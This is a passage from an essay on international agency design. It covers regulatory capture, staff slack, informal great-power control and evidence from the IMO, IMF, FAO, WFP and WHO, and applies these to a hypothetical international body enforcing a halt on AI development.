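Industry, like governments, has an interest in the findings. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. His article became the standard reference for "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never used the phrase.

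Stigler's explanation is that producers have more reason than the public to pay attention to a policy that benefits them. He estimated that American quotas on imported oil cost $5 billion a year or more. That was only about $25 per American, too little for most people to study the policy or organize against it, while every oil company knew exactly what the quotas were worth. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's point that a small group of producers can organize more easily than a large, scattered public. The producers can lobby, pay for campaigns, and offer politicians jobs when they leave office.

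Stigler thought that industries often want the state to keep out newcomers more than they want cash, which they would have to share with those newcomers. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Industries also use rules against rivals. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

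Stigler then tested whether state limits on truck weight reflected the railways' interests. Trucks threatened railways mainly on short journeys, so he expected stricter limits in states with short average rail hauls. He found that pattern, and also that states with more farm trucks and better roads allowed heavier vehicles. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is evidence of industry influence, though not of total control. Farmers evidently had influence too, and a legislature that cared only about the public would also have allowed heavier trucks on stronger roads.

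Later economists softened the claim. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. For example, American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and established companies can bear the cost far more easily than small ones.

An AI halt would be a barrier to newcomers by design. The leading companies might well prefer no halt, and Stigler accepted that some regulation plainly hurts the industry it covers. But companies that could not prevent a halt would try to shape it. They might press for a threshold just above their existing models, so that they could keep selling those models while nobody was allowed to build better ones. Anyone looking only for lax enforcement would miss this kind of capture, because the companies would want the rule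 strictly enforced against everyone else.

They would also hold much of the knowledge that the regulator needed. If a new training method reached a forbidden capability with a tenth of the usual computation, the engineers who had tried it would know first. Staff who needed the engineers' help to understand the method would be reluctant to quarrel with them, and might come to see the problem as they did. The legal scholar Richard Posner wrote in 1969 that commissions closely involved with one industry face strong pressure from it (reprinted in Technology Liberation Front, 2010). He thought that treating a commission as an arm of the legislature made this worse, because interest groups are naturally powerful in legislatures. A company could lobby a halt body's member governments in the same way, and critics make similar complaints about industry influence at ICAO and WHO. Insulating the staff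 from governments would close that route, but would leave the staff to deal with the companies on their own.

Governments and companies can influence an agency's staff through the prospect of future jobs. A 35-year-old inspector who hopes to work for an AI company, or for her own government, has a reason not to offend it. Alter found the international judges she interviewed fairly relaxed about their future employment, partly because many were close to retirement. A halt body could not easily recruit inspectors that late in their careers, because large training runs are recent and most people with experience of them are in mid-career.

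### Whom an insulated agency answers to

The obvious objection is that staff whom neither governments nor companies can influence answer to nobody. Vaubel's long chain from voters to international officials would then break altogether. Majone acknowledges that elected governments can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy, and that this loss of legitimacy may be the greatest drawback of delegation.

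His answer is to control the agency's procedures and leave the decisions to the agency. The law should give it a narrow mandate, so that outsiders can judge its results against a definite aim. The agency should have to publish its reasons, so that critics and other experts can examine them. A court should be able to strike down decisions that exceed the mandate or lack adequate reasons. Independence and accountability can then support each other. He thought British regulators in the 1990s had too little of both. Ministers could pressure them, and the law gave them an incentive not to state their reasons, since courts cannot easily review unexplained decisions.

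Majone would let governments overrule an agency, as long as doing so was neither too easy nor too hard. In Germany, the economics minister could permit a merger that the Federal Cartel Office had refused, but only after weighing the office's judgment against the benefits to the whole economy and getting the opinion of a second independent body. This made the interference visible to everyone, and ministers rarely overruled the office. Majone thought the European Central Bank had too little accountability for its power. Changing its status generally required every member state to agree to amend a treaty, and its only formal duty to account for itself was an annual report.

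He also wanted it to be clear who was to blame for a mistake. At a debate recorded by the European Commission, he criticized an arrangement in which scientists assessed a risk and the Commission then acted on their assessment. The Commission lacked the expertise to check the scientists' choices, and if something went wrong, each could blame the other. He preferred the head of the agency to be responsible for the whole process. The IAEA's division of work between its inspectors and its Board has the same weakness.

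Secrecy would make Majone's safeguards harder to apply to a halt body. A reviewing court would have to examine the evidence in private, and the public would have to trust the court as well as the inspectors. Judging the body by its results would also be hard, because outsiders might not be able to tell a successful halt from an unnecessary one.

A narrow mandate may be the hardest of the safeguards to provide. Majone thinks that when an agency's decisions have serious effects outside its field, only elected politicians should settle the conflict of values. Inspectors would answer a factual question when they determine whether a data centre exceeded an agreed limit, and a court could check how they did so. But the level of the limit affects medicine, defence and economic growth, so by Majone's reasoning the case for insulating the inspectors does not extend to whoever sets it.

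## The case that power and habit outweigh written rules

Other scholars think an agency's founding rules decide much less than people assume when they argue over terms of office, votes and budgets to prevent slack or capture. Some say the strongest states get their way whatever the charter says. Others say the staff follow professional and office habits that no founder wrote down.

### Institutions as a mirror of power

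John Mearsheimer (1994) argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that the most powerful states shape institutions to keep or enlarge their share of power, and that nobody can make them obey a rule that no longer suits them. He is a realist, meaning that he explains world politics by the competition for power among states that have no government above them. In his account, states can hurt one another, can never be certain of one another's intentions, and want above all to survive. They therefore care less about how much they gain from an agreement than about whether a rival gains more, and they worry that the rival will cheat. He accepts that NATO, his example, helped to prevent a third world war, but he mainly credits the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union, and regards NATO as basically an American tool for managing that balance.

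On this view, a charter mostly reflects who was strong when the founders signed it. The superpowers signed arms control agreements during the Cold War, and Mearsheimer thinks rivals can make such deals when the terms roughly match each side's strength and address the fear of cheating. But he sees a special danger in military agreements, because a side that cheats can quickly gain a decisive lead. A secret training run might give a country the same kind of lead, so a realist would expect an AI halt to last only as long as each leading AI power thought it was not falling behind.

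Critics asked why major governments keep investing in institutions that make so little difference. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer a more hopeful theory, which would mean that they had misjudged their own interests for decades. His account also has trouble explaining why the United States softened UNEP's Caribbean plan but could not sway the weapons inspectors over Iraq, although it was the most powerful member in both cases and cared far more about Iraq.

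### Why weaker members tolerate informal control

Randall Stone, in *Controlling Institutions*, treats power as central but argues that rules also matter. He distinguishes formal power, such as votes, vetoes and committee seats, from informal power, the ability to get a result outside the normal channels, for example by telephoning the head of the agency before the board meets. What he calls structural power underlies both. A state has it if it has an attractive alternative to the agency and would hurt the other members by taking it.

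The leading state can promise to follow the agency's rules, but everyone knows it would do better to leave if a decision hurt it badly. Others can therefore believe its promise only for decisions it can accept. A weaker member has nowhere better to go, so its promise is easier to believe. Since all the members lose if the leader leaves, they reach an understanding that they rarely state openly. In ordinary times, the weaker members have a larger share of the votes and seats than their strength alone would win them. When the leader's interests are strongly at stake, they let it take temporary control. The threat of exit works even when unspoken, and it is credible, since the United States has left WHO.

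An invented example shows why the leader nevertheless holds back in ordinary years. Suppose membership is worth 10 points a year to the leader and going it alone is worth 6. The agency's decisions take away 1 point in an ordinary year and would take away 30 in a crisis year. The leader can get its way by working behind the scenes, but it then loses 2 points through bad publicity and lost trust. In an ordinary year it obeys, because obeying leaves it with 9 points and interfering would leave it with 8. In a crisis, obeying would leave it with −20 and quitting with 6, so it interferes, keeps 8 and stays.

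If the leader lost less than 1 point by interfering, it would interfere every year. If it lost more than 4, it would quit in the first crisis. The other members therefore want the loss to be large enough to deter interference in ordinary years but small enough that the leader stays in a crisis. They have less room to arrange this when the leader has a better alternative. If going it alone were worth 8 points, for example, the leader would quit rather than lose more than 2.

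Weaker members also do better to leave if the leader takes over too often. Suppose one of them gains 5 points in a year when the agency follows its rules, loses 10 in a year when the leader takes over, and would get 0 outside the agency. If the leader takes over one year in ten, this member still averages 3.5 points a year. If the leader takes over more than one year in three, the member should leave.

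How hard it is for a powerful member to interfere with an agency depends largely on the kind of work the agency does. According to Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, courts are the hardest to influence, because judges must justify their rulings with legal reasons. Where states themselves make the rules in open debate, a powerful member has to exert its influence earlier, when the agenda is set. Officials with executive discretion are the easiest to influence, because they can decide quietly. A halt body would be vulnerable to this, since its inspectors and director would mostly exercise discretion of this kind.

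Stone's main evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where a weak Executive Board and a strong management allow the United States to influence decisions informally. His model implies that the United States will seek exceptions to the Fund's rules only for countries that matter to it, and only when they urgently need money. He tests this against the Fund's records of which loan conditions it changed or waived, and follows crises in Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Argentina. Such exceptions do not by themselves prove favouritism, because a collapse in a large economy can hurt everyone. But Stone thinks the Fund has favoured American preferences so heavily that it has lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. If so, the United States has used its influence too much, because the Fund is now less useful to it.

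Other researchers have found informal practices in many agencies. In the journal issue that Stone introduced in 2013, most contributors thought these practices served powerful states. Kleine disagreed about the European Union, arguing that its governments depart from their voting rules to help one another through domestic political trouble, while discouraging unjustified pleas for special treatment.

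Stone also expects that several strong states would have to share informal control. As more of them learned to manipulate the agenda, deep cooperation would become impossible without more open and legalistic rules. The United States and China would each resist the other's informal influence over a halt body, so their rivalry might give them a reason to want formal rules, which a single dominant power would not have.

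### What staff do out of habit

A charter also leaves out most of what happens inside an organization. Barnett and Finnemore's *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* starts from the German sociologist Max Weber's view that bureaucracies have power because people accept expertise and impersonal rules as legitimate. Officials exercise power when they decide what the rules mean, even if they seem to be "just doing their job." At UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, the working definition of a refugee strongly influences who gets protection, and staff have made life-and-death decisions about refugees without consulting them.

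Barnett and Finnemore argue that the same routines and training can lead staff to defeat their agency's purpose. The officials do what they have learned to do and produce a result that no member ordered. This differs from slack as Vaubel describes it, in which officials are idle or try to enlarge their budgets.

Organizations sometimes treat a procedure as if it were the goal. The UN came to treat elections as the sign that a peace operation had succeeded, and held them even where its own officials thought them premature. In Bosnia, elections ratified the ethnic separation that outside powers had intervened to prevent. Staff may also apply a familiar remedy in the wrong place. During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, much as it had in Latin America, although the Asian governments had not been overspending. The IMF later admitted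 that this made matters worse.

Exceptions can also become normal practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in her study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and Barnett and Finnemore see it at UNHCR. Before 1980, the agency insisted that any refugee's return home be safe and voluntary. Its staff then made small exceptions to this principle, each for its own reasons, and involuntary returns became more frequent.

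A halt body could easily acquire such habits. Its staff would count chips and computation because their forms recorded them, and might keep counting them long after the count had become a poor guide to what a model could do. If they once excused a major laboratory's late declaration for a good reason, they might start excusing late declarations every year, and new inspectors would not know that anyone had ever thought this risky.

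It is unclear how often this happens. Barnett and Finnemore say only that bureaucracy makes dysfunction more likely, and they chose their examples to illustrate the idea. They knew of no study of how exceptions become normal in an international agency. Outside pressure may also explain part of the UNHCR case, since the agency's regional offices were more willing than its lawyers to accept risky refugee returns that would satisfy member states. Cortell and Peterson add that a theory of office culture explains what staff want but not when they get it. To explain when staff succeed, they use the agency's discretion and its members' voting rules.

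### The shipping vote

A powerful state can also put pressure on the agency's other members instead of its staff. This happened at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft "net-zero framework" that would require ships to use progressively cleaner fuel. Owners of ships that missed the targets would pay into a fund to help developing countries clean up their own shipping. The members planned to adopt the framework at a special session in London that October.

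The United States openly opposed the climate measure. In August, cabinet secretaries announced that they would "not hesitate to retaliate" against its supporters, and shortly before the session they threatened visa restrictions, fees and other penalties. The two sides dispute what happened in private. Nine diplomats told Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, that American officials had told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors could no longer go ashore in American ports, and had warned Caribbean diplomats that the United States might bar them from entry. They also said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had telephoned several governments himself.

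European delegates reported similar treatment. In *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025), one official described summonses to the American embassy and threats to family members' visas. The State Department called the accusations of bullying false, but the administration acknowledged that it had derailed the deal. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said he had personally spoken to officials in about 20 countries.

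On 17 October, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and won by 57 votes to 49. The motion needed 54 votes, according to Lloyd's List, so it would have failed if four of its supporters had voted against it. Russia, China and the big oil exporters supported it. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reported that some governments that had backed the framework in April also did. The threats could therefore have decided the vote by moving only a few countries, but it is harder to establish whether they did. A State Department official said that some of these governments already had reservations, and a government that had changed its vote out of fear would probably say the same. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said in an interview carried by SpaceDaily that he had never experienced such a meeting in 28 years.

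The campaign continued in 2026. *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* (Schonhardt 2026) describes a draft American cable that asked members to stop considering the framework and declared that the United States "will not tolerate" the fund. Liberia and Panama, which register a large share of the world's ships, joined Argentina in proposing a version with no direct carbon fee. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler 2026) reports that the original framework still survived a round of talks in early September largely intact.

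The framework fared worse at the meeting that ended on 4 December. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reported that most members still supported it, now including China. But instead of reconvening the special session or voting on the framework, members approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks in April 2027. The outline leaves the new emissions targets open and would let shipping companies invest in green projects, perhaps at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq had suggested this option. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned.

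Dominguez said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on the detailed regulations (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). The main shipowners' association even praised a return of diplomacy and cooperation (Ship & Bunker, *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). The threats of 2025 may have made new ones unnecessary, but a freely negotiated compromise would have looked much the same.

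The IMO's staff carried out what the members decided, so nobody had to capture them, and insulating them from governments would not have helped. The case is also a problem for defenders of collective control, because a vote protects weak states from a strong one only if they can cast it freely. The United States based its threats on its control of visas, tariffs and ports, which the IMO's founding rules do not cover.

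Stone's model only partly fits the case. The United States threatened to punish other members rather than to leave, perhaps because American ships would still have had to pay the charge in foreign ports if it had left. It also showed little of the restraint the model predicts. David Goldwyn, a former American diplomat, told Friedman and colleagues that no dire matter of national security was at stake, and compared the tactics to firing a cruise missile over a traffic violation. Bad publicity restrains a government only if the government minds it, and five days after the vote Wright was at a think tank taking credit for the campaign.

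### Why states fight over rules they can break

American officials' efforts to block the IMO's Net-Zero Framework suggest that written rules do matter. They collected votes against the framework when they could have let it pass and ignored it. Its supporters had to worry about the rules too. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* pointed out that states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing afterwards, so a narrow win might not have lasted.

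Stone replies persuasively that formal rules decide what an agency does in ordinary times and help determine how much a state must give up to get around them in a crisis. Weaker members fight for votes because they receive them in return for tolerating the leader's interventions. A strong state wants favourable rules because it must give something up each time it uses informal influence. This defends Stone's version of the argument but not the starkest realist one, since a government would be unlikely to threaten others over a text that had no effect of its own.

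But hard bargaining over a rule doesn't prove that the rule will bind. In the journal issue that Stone introduced, Marcoux and Urpelainen argue that states write many enforcement clauses they never intend to use. Koremenos finds that powerful states often keep enforcement out of a treaty because they prefer to handle it informally. A treaty's written penalties may therefore overstate or understate its strength.

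Stone's reply is less reassuring for a halt body, because the bargain he describes depends on long stretches of ordinary business. Keeping the chip register might provide some. But a leading AI state would have much at stake whenever the body lowered the training threshold, inspected that state's largest data centre or accused its best company of a breach. If the state treated each of these as a crisis, weaker members would control only the least important decisions.

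## How often do staff defy states, and does it do harm?

Scholars who fear slack expect agencies to do worse work when they escape control, while those who fear capture expect worse work when member states interfere. Both sides long argued from single cases, such as the IMF or the European Commission. A few researchers have since compared many agencies, and their results on harm support those who fear capture, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

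### Counting slack by its punishment

Slack is hard to observe because staff who shirk have reason to hide it, so Heldt and colleagues looked for members' reactions to it. They searched standardized management reports on sixteen UN bodies, published by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an independent oversight office. They looked for four signs that members were unhappy: hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a committee to monitor the staff, cutting the budget, and cutting the number of staff. An agency scored 0 with none of these signs, 0.3 with one, 0.7 with two, and 1 with three or more. Any score above 0.5 counted as slack. The World Tourism Organization appears twice, before and after a reorganization, and eleven of the resulting seventeen cases showed slack.

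Heldt and colleagues then rated each case on four features: whether authority inside the agency was spread among many units, whether the secretariat rather than the member states controlled hiring and promotion, how much access outside groups had, and how vague the mandate was. Two researchers read each report independently and settled disagreements with the rest of the team. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that regularly accompany an outcome, instead of estimating each feature's effect separately.

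They found two such combinations. The first, a secretariat that controlled hiring and wide access for outsiders, occurred in seven cases, including WHO. The second, control of hiring with dispersed authority and a vague mandate, occurred in three. Every case with either combination showed slack. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, fits both, so together they account for nine of the eleven cases.

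Control of hiring seems to matter most. The secretariat controlled hiring in eleven cases, and ten of those showed slack. Member states controlled it in the other six, and only one of those showed slack. The exception was the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, where a few donors influenced appointments through earmarked money, but an unfinished merger had left two sets of governing bodies and budgets. The World Tourism Organization comes closest to a before-and-after test. Its slack score fell from 1 to 0.3 when the balance in hiring shifted toward its members, but authority inside the organization also became more dispersed over the same period, so hiring may not explain the whole fall.

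The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) was the only agency where managers controlled hiring but there was little sign of slack. Heldt and colleagues point to its precise mandate and rapid staff turnover. In the year to June 2001, it issued 6,477 short-term contracts, almost twice the number of its regular staff. People on such contracts have little time to develop a common purpose of their own.

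ICAO showed no slack. Governments on its Council took part in daily management and in appointing professional staff. That left staff little room to disobey, but it doesn't rule out capture, which can work through member governments. The IAEA scored 0.3 for slack, because of a budget cut.

These scores miss any slack that nobody punished, and they count punishments that had other causes, as Heldt and colleagues acknowledge. They can also reflect one member's anger rather than the judgment of all. The article's examples of slippage include UNESCO's admission of Palestine in 2011, after which the United States stopped paying its dues. But UNESCO's member states had voted for the admission by a large majority, so the staff can hardly have defied their collective principal.

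Much also depends on the coders' judgment. The International Labour Organization (ILO) counts as a case of slack only because the coders gave double weight to one sign, a monitoring committee, which members might set up simply as good management. The coders also rated WHO's mandate as fully precise, despite its very broad objective. Rating it as vague would not have changed the result, since WHO already fits the first combination, but in a sample of seventeen, a few different ratings elsewhere could change it.

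### Does tighter control make staff obey?

Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *More control–less agency slack?*, dispute the assumption that more control means less slack. They separately measured how much control members had over eight secretariats and how inclined each secretariat was to pursue its own ideas. Loosely controlled staff were not always inclined to do so, and tightly controlled staff sometimes were.

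Jankauskas's doctoral thesis, *Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations* (2021), contains an earlier version of the study that gives the scores. The control index runs from 0 to 6 and covers how often the governing board meets, whether evaluators report to the members, whether the head must consult members on senior appointments, how many staff come from the five main donor countries, how hard it is to assemble a vote against the staff, and how much of the budget donors earmark. The second index, also from 0 to 6, measures what the thesis calls opportunism. It draws on 131 interviews with officials and is higher where staff mobilize outside support for their own proposals, raise new issues without being asked, or use their formal powers strategically.

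The IMF had the tightest control over its staff, at about 4.9, but they scored 5.5 for opportunism. One official said that managers sometimes delivered papers on major questions late, so that in an emergency the Board had to follow their approach. NATO's secretariat had the loosest control, at 2.1, but scored only 1.5 for opportunism. Two other bodies fit better with the usual theory that staff are more opportunistic when control is looser. UNHCR had loose control (2.4) and the most opportunistic staff (6), while the ILO had somewhat tighter control (2.8) and the least opportunistic staff (1). The thesis suggests that control limits what staff can do but does not determine how they are inclined to behave.

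Across the eight bodies, the two scores have a weak positive correlation of about 0.3, which falls to roughly zero without the IMF. The usual theory, that control restrains staff, predicts a strong negative correlation. Eight cases cannot prove that control has no effect, and members may tighten control over staff they already find too independent, which would hide any benefit.

However, staff can be opportunistic in this sense without defying anyone, as when they campaign for a proposal that the members then freely adopt. The NATO result is also less surprising than its control score suggests. NATO's council of ambassadors meets at least once a week, and nearly half of its international civilian staff come from five countries. Cortell and Peterson, who studied the same secretariat, thought its founders had deliberately left it little room to act alone. An index that gave more weight to frequent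 meetings might have placed NATO among the tightly controlled bodies.

The two studies both cover FAO, the ILO and WHO, but their results differ. Of the eight organizations in Jankauskas, the ILO has the least opportunistic staff, yet Heldt and colleagues count it as a case of slack. FAO's staff score 4.5 out of 6 for opportunism, but FAO shows little slack. WHO is in the middle of one scale and toward the high end of the other. One study records how members reacted and the other how staff usually work, and neither counts acts of defiance. The best available estimate of how often staff defy states, eleven cases in seventeen, is therefore poor.

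### Whether defiance does harm

Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, asks whether agencies with more independent staff do better or worse work, which is a more useful question for anyone designing an agency. Lall argues that states' conflicts of interest do more damage than those of staff. Officials who want bigger budgets and more influence usually do better if their agency succeeds, so their ambitions need not conflict with its purpose. States agree on a common aim when they found an agency, but later events give each of them reasons to use it for narrower ends. Majone makes the same kind of argument about promises that governments will later be tempted to break.

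Lall tested this on 53 organizations. He measured performance using reviews by five donor governments (Britain, Australia, Sweden, the Netherlands and Denmark), which rated how far agencies achieved their aims, used money well and responded to the people they affected. To measure independence in practice, he surveyed the organizations between 2013 and 2015 and examined their accounts. An organization scored higher if its staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and prepared the board's agenda, if the board decided by majority vote, and if money came from sources other than states. Lall scored formal independence on the same points, using only the written rules.

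International organizations with more independence in practice tended to receive better performance ratings from governments. On a scale from 0 to 1, each extra point of independence (out of six) was associated with a rating about 0.11 higher. The relationship was statistically significant for four of the five governments' ratings and for their average. Formal independence had no significant relationship with any of them.

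Independence under the written rules was also a poor guide to independence in practice. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.35, and their rounded scores differed in almost four fifths of the organizations. Lall describes the correlation as statistically insignificant, although one of that size among 53 cases would normally count as significant. Good rules may therefore help a little, but they do not guarantee independence in practice.

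An obvious alternative explanation for the results is that states leave successful agencies alone. Lall tried to rule this out with a statistical method that uses the technical difficulty of an agency's work as a stand-in for independence. The method works only if technical difficulty affects performance solely through independence, and Lall accepts that nobody can verify this. For example, agencies doing technical work might also hire better-qualified people.

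A second doubt is that the ratings came from rich donor governments, which might give high marks to agencies that serve them. Lall found that the governments mostly agreed with one another, and to a fair degree with a survey that included developing countries, but a shared preference among donors for agencies that deliver visible aid would be harder to detect. More than three quarters of the organizations worked in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health. Few agencies in those fields have to accuse a great power of breaking an agreement, so the average benefit of independence may not carry over to inspectors, who would face stronger pressure and whose mistakes would have larger consequences.

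Lall also defines independence more narrowly than the word suggests. Majority voting scores higher than a unanimity rule because no single state can block a decision, but the member states are still in charge. Lall's results may therefore partly reflect the advantage of collective control over individual vetoes, which defenders of member control could accept. The results are stronger evidence against interference by single states than against supervision by all of them.

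### Two food agencies

Lall compared FAO with the World Food Programme (WFP) to show how interference causes harm. Both aim to reduce hunger and have nearly universal membership, and at the time each employed about 4,000 full-time staff. Among fifty organizations that British and Australian officials had rated, the WFP ranked eighth and FAO fifth from the bottom.

Under FAO's constitution, the Director-General proposes policy and the governing bodies decide most questions by majority vote. In practice, committees of state delegates draw up the main proposals, and the governing bodies nearly always wait for consensus. In FAO's early decades, Western food exporters, above all the United States, used the influence this gave them to protect their sales. They blocked a 1946 staff plan for a world food reserve, and in 1954 they obtained guidelines to stop food aid from displacing commercial imports.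 When developing countries later gained the majority and asked for more aid, rich members delayed or withheld their contributions.

The WFP's staff write its plans, and its board mostly approves them. During the Cold War the staff pushed through projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other countries friendly to the Soviet Union, despite American opposition. In most of these cases the United States expected to lose a vote, so it did not block consensus. The number of people receiving WFP food rose from 15 million in 1980 to an average of 97 million a year in the decade before the study.

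The comparison is imperfect because moving food is easier to count than improving a country's farming, and an organization that ships millions of tonnes of food will naturally spend a smaller share of its budget on administration. Still, disobedient staff can hardly explain why the FAO did so much worse than the WFP, since Heldt and colleagues found little slack at the FAO and none at the WFP. Jankauskas also singles out the WFP as a body whose members trust the staff and supervise them lightly, while the staff try to find solutions that suit the whole membership.

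### What secures independence in practice

If the written rules of FAO and the WFP were similarly generous, something else must have protected the WFP. The first of Lall's two explanations is technical complexity. Delegates cannot easily rewrite a plan to move food within days through ports, aircraft and warehouses in several countries, or see which governments would gain from it. In 2011, more than half of the WFP's senior managers had advanced degrees in engineering or business administration. At FAO, only the Director-General had an advanced degree in agricultural science or public health.

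The second is alliances with charities, businesses and other international bodies. The WFP worked with about 1,250 non-governmental groups, which together with its other partners spent 82 times as much as the WFP itself. FAO's partners spent only seven times as much as FAO, and more than half of its partnerships were mainly nominal. When governments try to interfere, a partner with money, similar aims and real work at stake will lobby them at home. A WFP official credited groups such as CARE and Save the Children with helping to persuade the United States to drop its long opposition to buying food near where people needed it. Across all 53 organizations, strong alliances and complex work both predicted independence in practice, while formal rules did not reliably predict it.

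*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) keeps Lall's earlier argument but revises the second cause. Its statistical chapter confirms that performance is correlated with how independent officials say they are, but not with how independent they are on paper. It also finds that independence is greater when an agency has more, deeper and broader alliances, and when its tasks are hard for states to monitor. A University of Oxford announcement quotes Lall's conclusion that institutions can be effective only if powerful members are kept from "capturing" them for narrow foreign policy ends.

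People who fear slack worry about these same protections. Heldt and colleagues identify wide access for outsiders as part of one path to slack, while Lall treats alliances with outsiders as a defence of the agency's purpose. Both agree that allies weaken member states' control. Whether that is good depends on what the allies want. Charities that deliver food share the WFP's aim, but the best-funded potential partners of a halt body would be AI companies, many of which would want weaker limits. Independent research groups and universities might be safer allies, but they would have much less money.

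Complexity can also do either good or harm. States would find secret inspections of data centres very hard to monitor, so by Lall's reasoning the inspectors would have a good deal of freedom in practice. They could use it to resist a government or to exaggerate a danger. However, a charter that gives inspectors freedom cannot ensure that they use it. *International Public Administrations in Environmental Governance* reports that the European Commission, though formally autonomous, anticipated control by member states and restrained itself.

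### WHO from the 1990s to SARS

WHO is a good test of these findings because critics have accused its staff, at different times, of doing too little, doing too much and obeying one member. The charge of doing too little dates from the 1990s. In 1993 the Joint Inspection Unit reported that WHO was falling short in its task of improving local health systems. Members froze the regular budget, and major donors cut their funding. Heldt and colleagues cite this to illustrate how punishment reveals slack. Their scores record no budget cut for WHO, probably because the reports they coded begin in 1999.

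Governments had other means of correction but found them hard to use. The Director-General, Hiroshi Nakajima, won a second term in 1993 although the United States and several other large donors opposed him. *Regaining control of errant agents?* (Heldt 2017), which compares WHO with the European Commission, argues that members' ability to regain control depends on the type of monitoring, how fragmented the organization is, and whether they can credibly threaten sanctions. WHO is fragmented by design because its regional offices are partly autonomous. Withholding money was the sanction that large donors could impose without winning a vote.

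It is less clear that the punishment helped. Lall's *Making International Institutions Work* describes WHO's autonomy and performance as both declining relentlessly over its life. It finds the opposite trend in both at Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, and at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. WHO's staff may have performed badly and rightly lost members' confidence, or members' interference and budget cuts may have made the performance worse. Both could be true, and a count of punishments cannot distinguish between them.

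The SARS outbreak of 2003 is the clearest case of WHO staff acting without states' permission. Gro Harlem Brundtland, the director-general, allowed them to issue travel warnings. Canada protested strongly when WHO advised against non-essential travel to Toronto in April. The staff withdrew the advice about a week later, citing improved conditions, but outsiders cannot tell how much the protest influenced the decision. By July, when WHO announced that the known chains of infection had been broken, SARS had killed nearly 800 people, far fewer than many had feared. Quarantine and hospital precautions did more than travel advice to stop the disease.

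Cortell and Peterson call this slippage, but the label is awkward because the World Health Assembly endorsed the same methods that May. China and Canada did not want the warnings, but the principal was the membership as a whole, which approved once it had seen the results. If the warnings had emptied Toronto's hotels over a harmless illness, members might well have punished the staff for the same conduct.

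A measure of slack based on punishment would also miss the episode, because approval came later. If an agency defied its members only once and they later welcomed the decision, it would score 0 on the scale that Heldt and colleagues use. They recognize this problem, and cite the euro crisis as a case in which the European Central Bank helped to achieve what governments needed by going beyond precise instructions. A scale that leaves out successful defiance will make defiance look more harmful than it is.

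### What the Director-General may do alone

After SARS, members revised the International Health Regulations to cover any event that might spread disease across borders, instead of a short list of diseases. The Assembly adopted the new rules in 2005, and they took effect in 2007. WHO may still use unofficial reports but must ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses WHO's offer to work together and the risk is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other governments.

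The Director-General can also declare a "public health emergency of international concern", WHO's formal alarm under these rules. The Director-General must first consult the affected state and an emergency committee of outside experts, but neither can veto the declaration, and it doesn't require a vote of member governments. WHO first used the power in 2009, for swine flu, and critics later questioned some advisers' ties to drug companies. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Director-General since 2017, declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease, although most of the committee had opposed it.

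The Director-General has less power over what follows a declaration. He or she can issue temporary recommendations on travel, trade and health measures, but states need not follow them, and they lapse after three months unless renewed. WHO cannot fine a government for hiding an outbreak or send investigators into a country without its consent. Amendments that came into force in September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General also declares, but they did not give WHO a right of entry.

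### Covid-19 and the charge of deference

These powers were available when a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019. On 14 January 2020 WHO repeated on social media that preliminary Chinese investigations had found no clear evidence of transmission between people. The emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and Tedros did not declare an emergency. He flew to Beijing, met President Xi Jinping on 28 January, and declared an emergency on 30 January. He also publicly praised China's openness, while WHO officials were complaining privately that China was slow to share information, according to recordings that journalists later obtained.

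An independent panel that reviewed the response at the Assembly's request concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020. Before the panel reported, President Trump had accused WHO of being under China's control and begun to withdraw the United States, which his successor reversed in January 2021. Heldt and colleagues mention Trump's complaint that WHO had failed to fulfil its mandate when they discuss shirking. But the charge that WHO deferred to China is one of capture, and closer supervision by governments could make capture worse.

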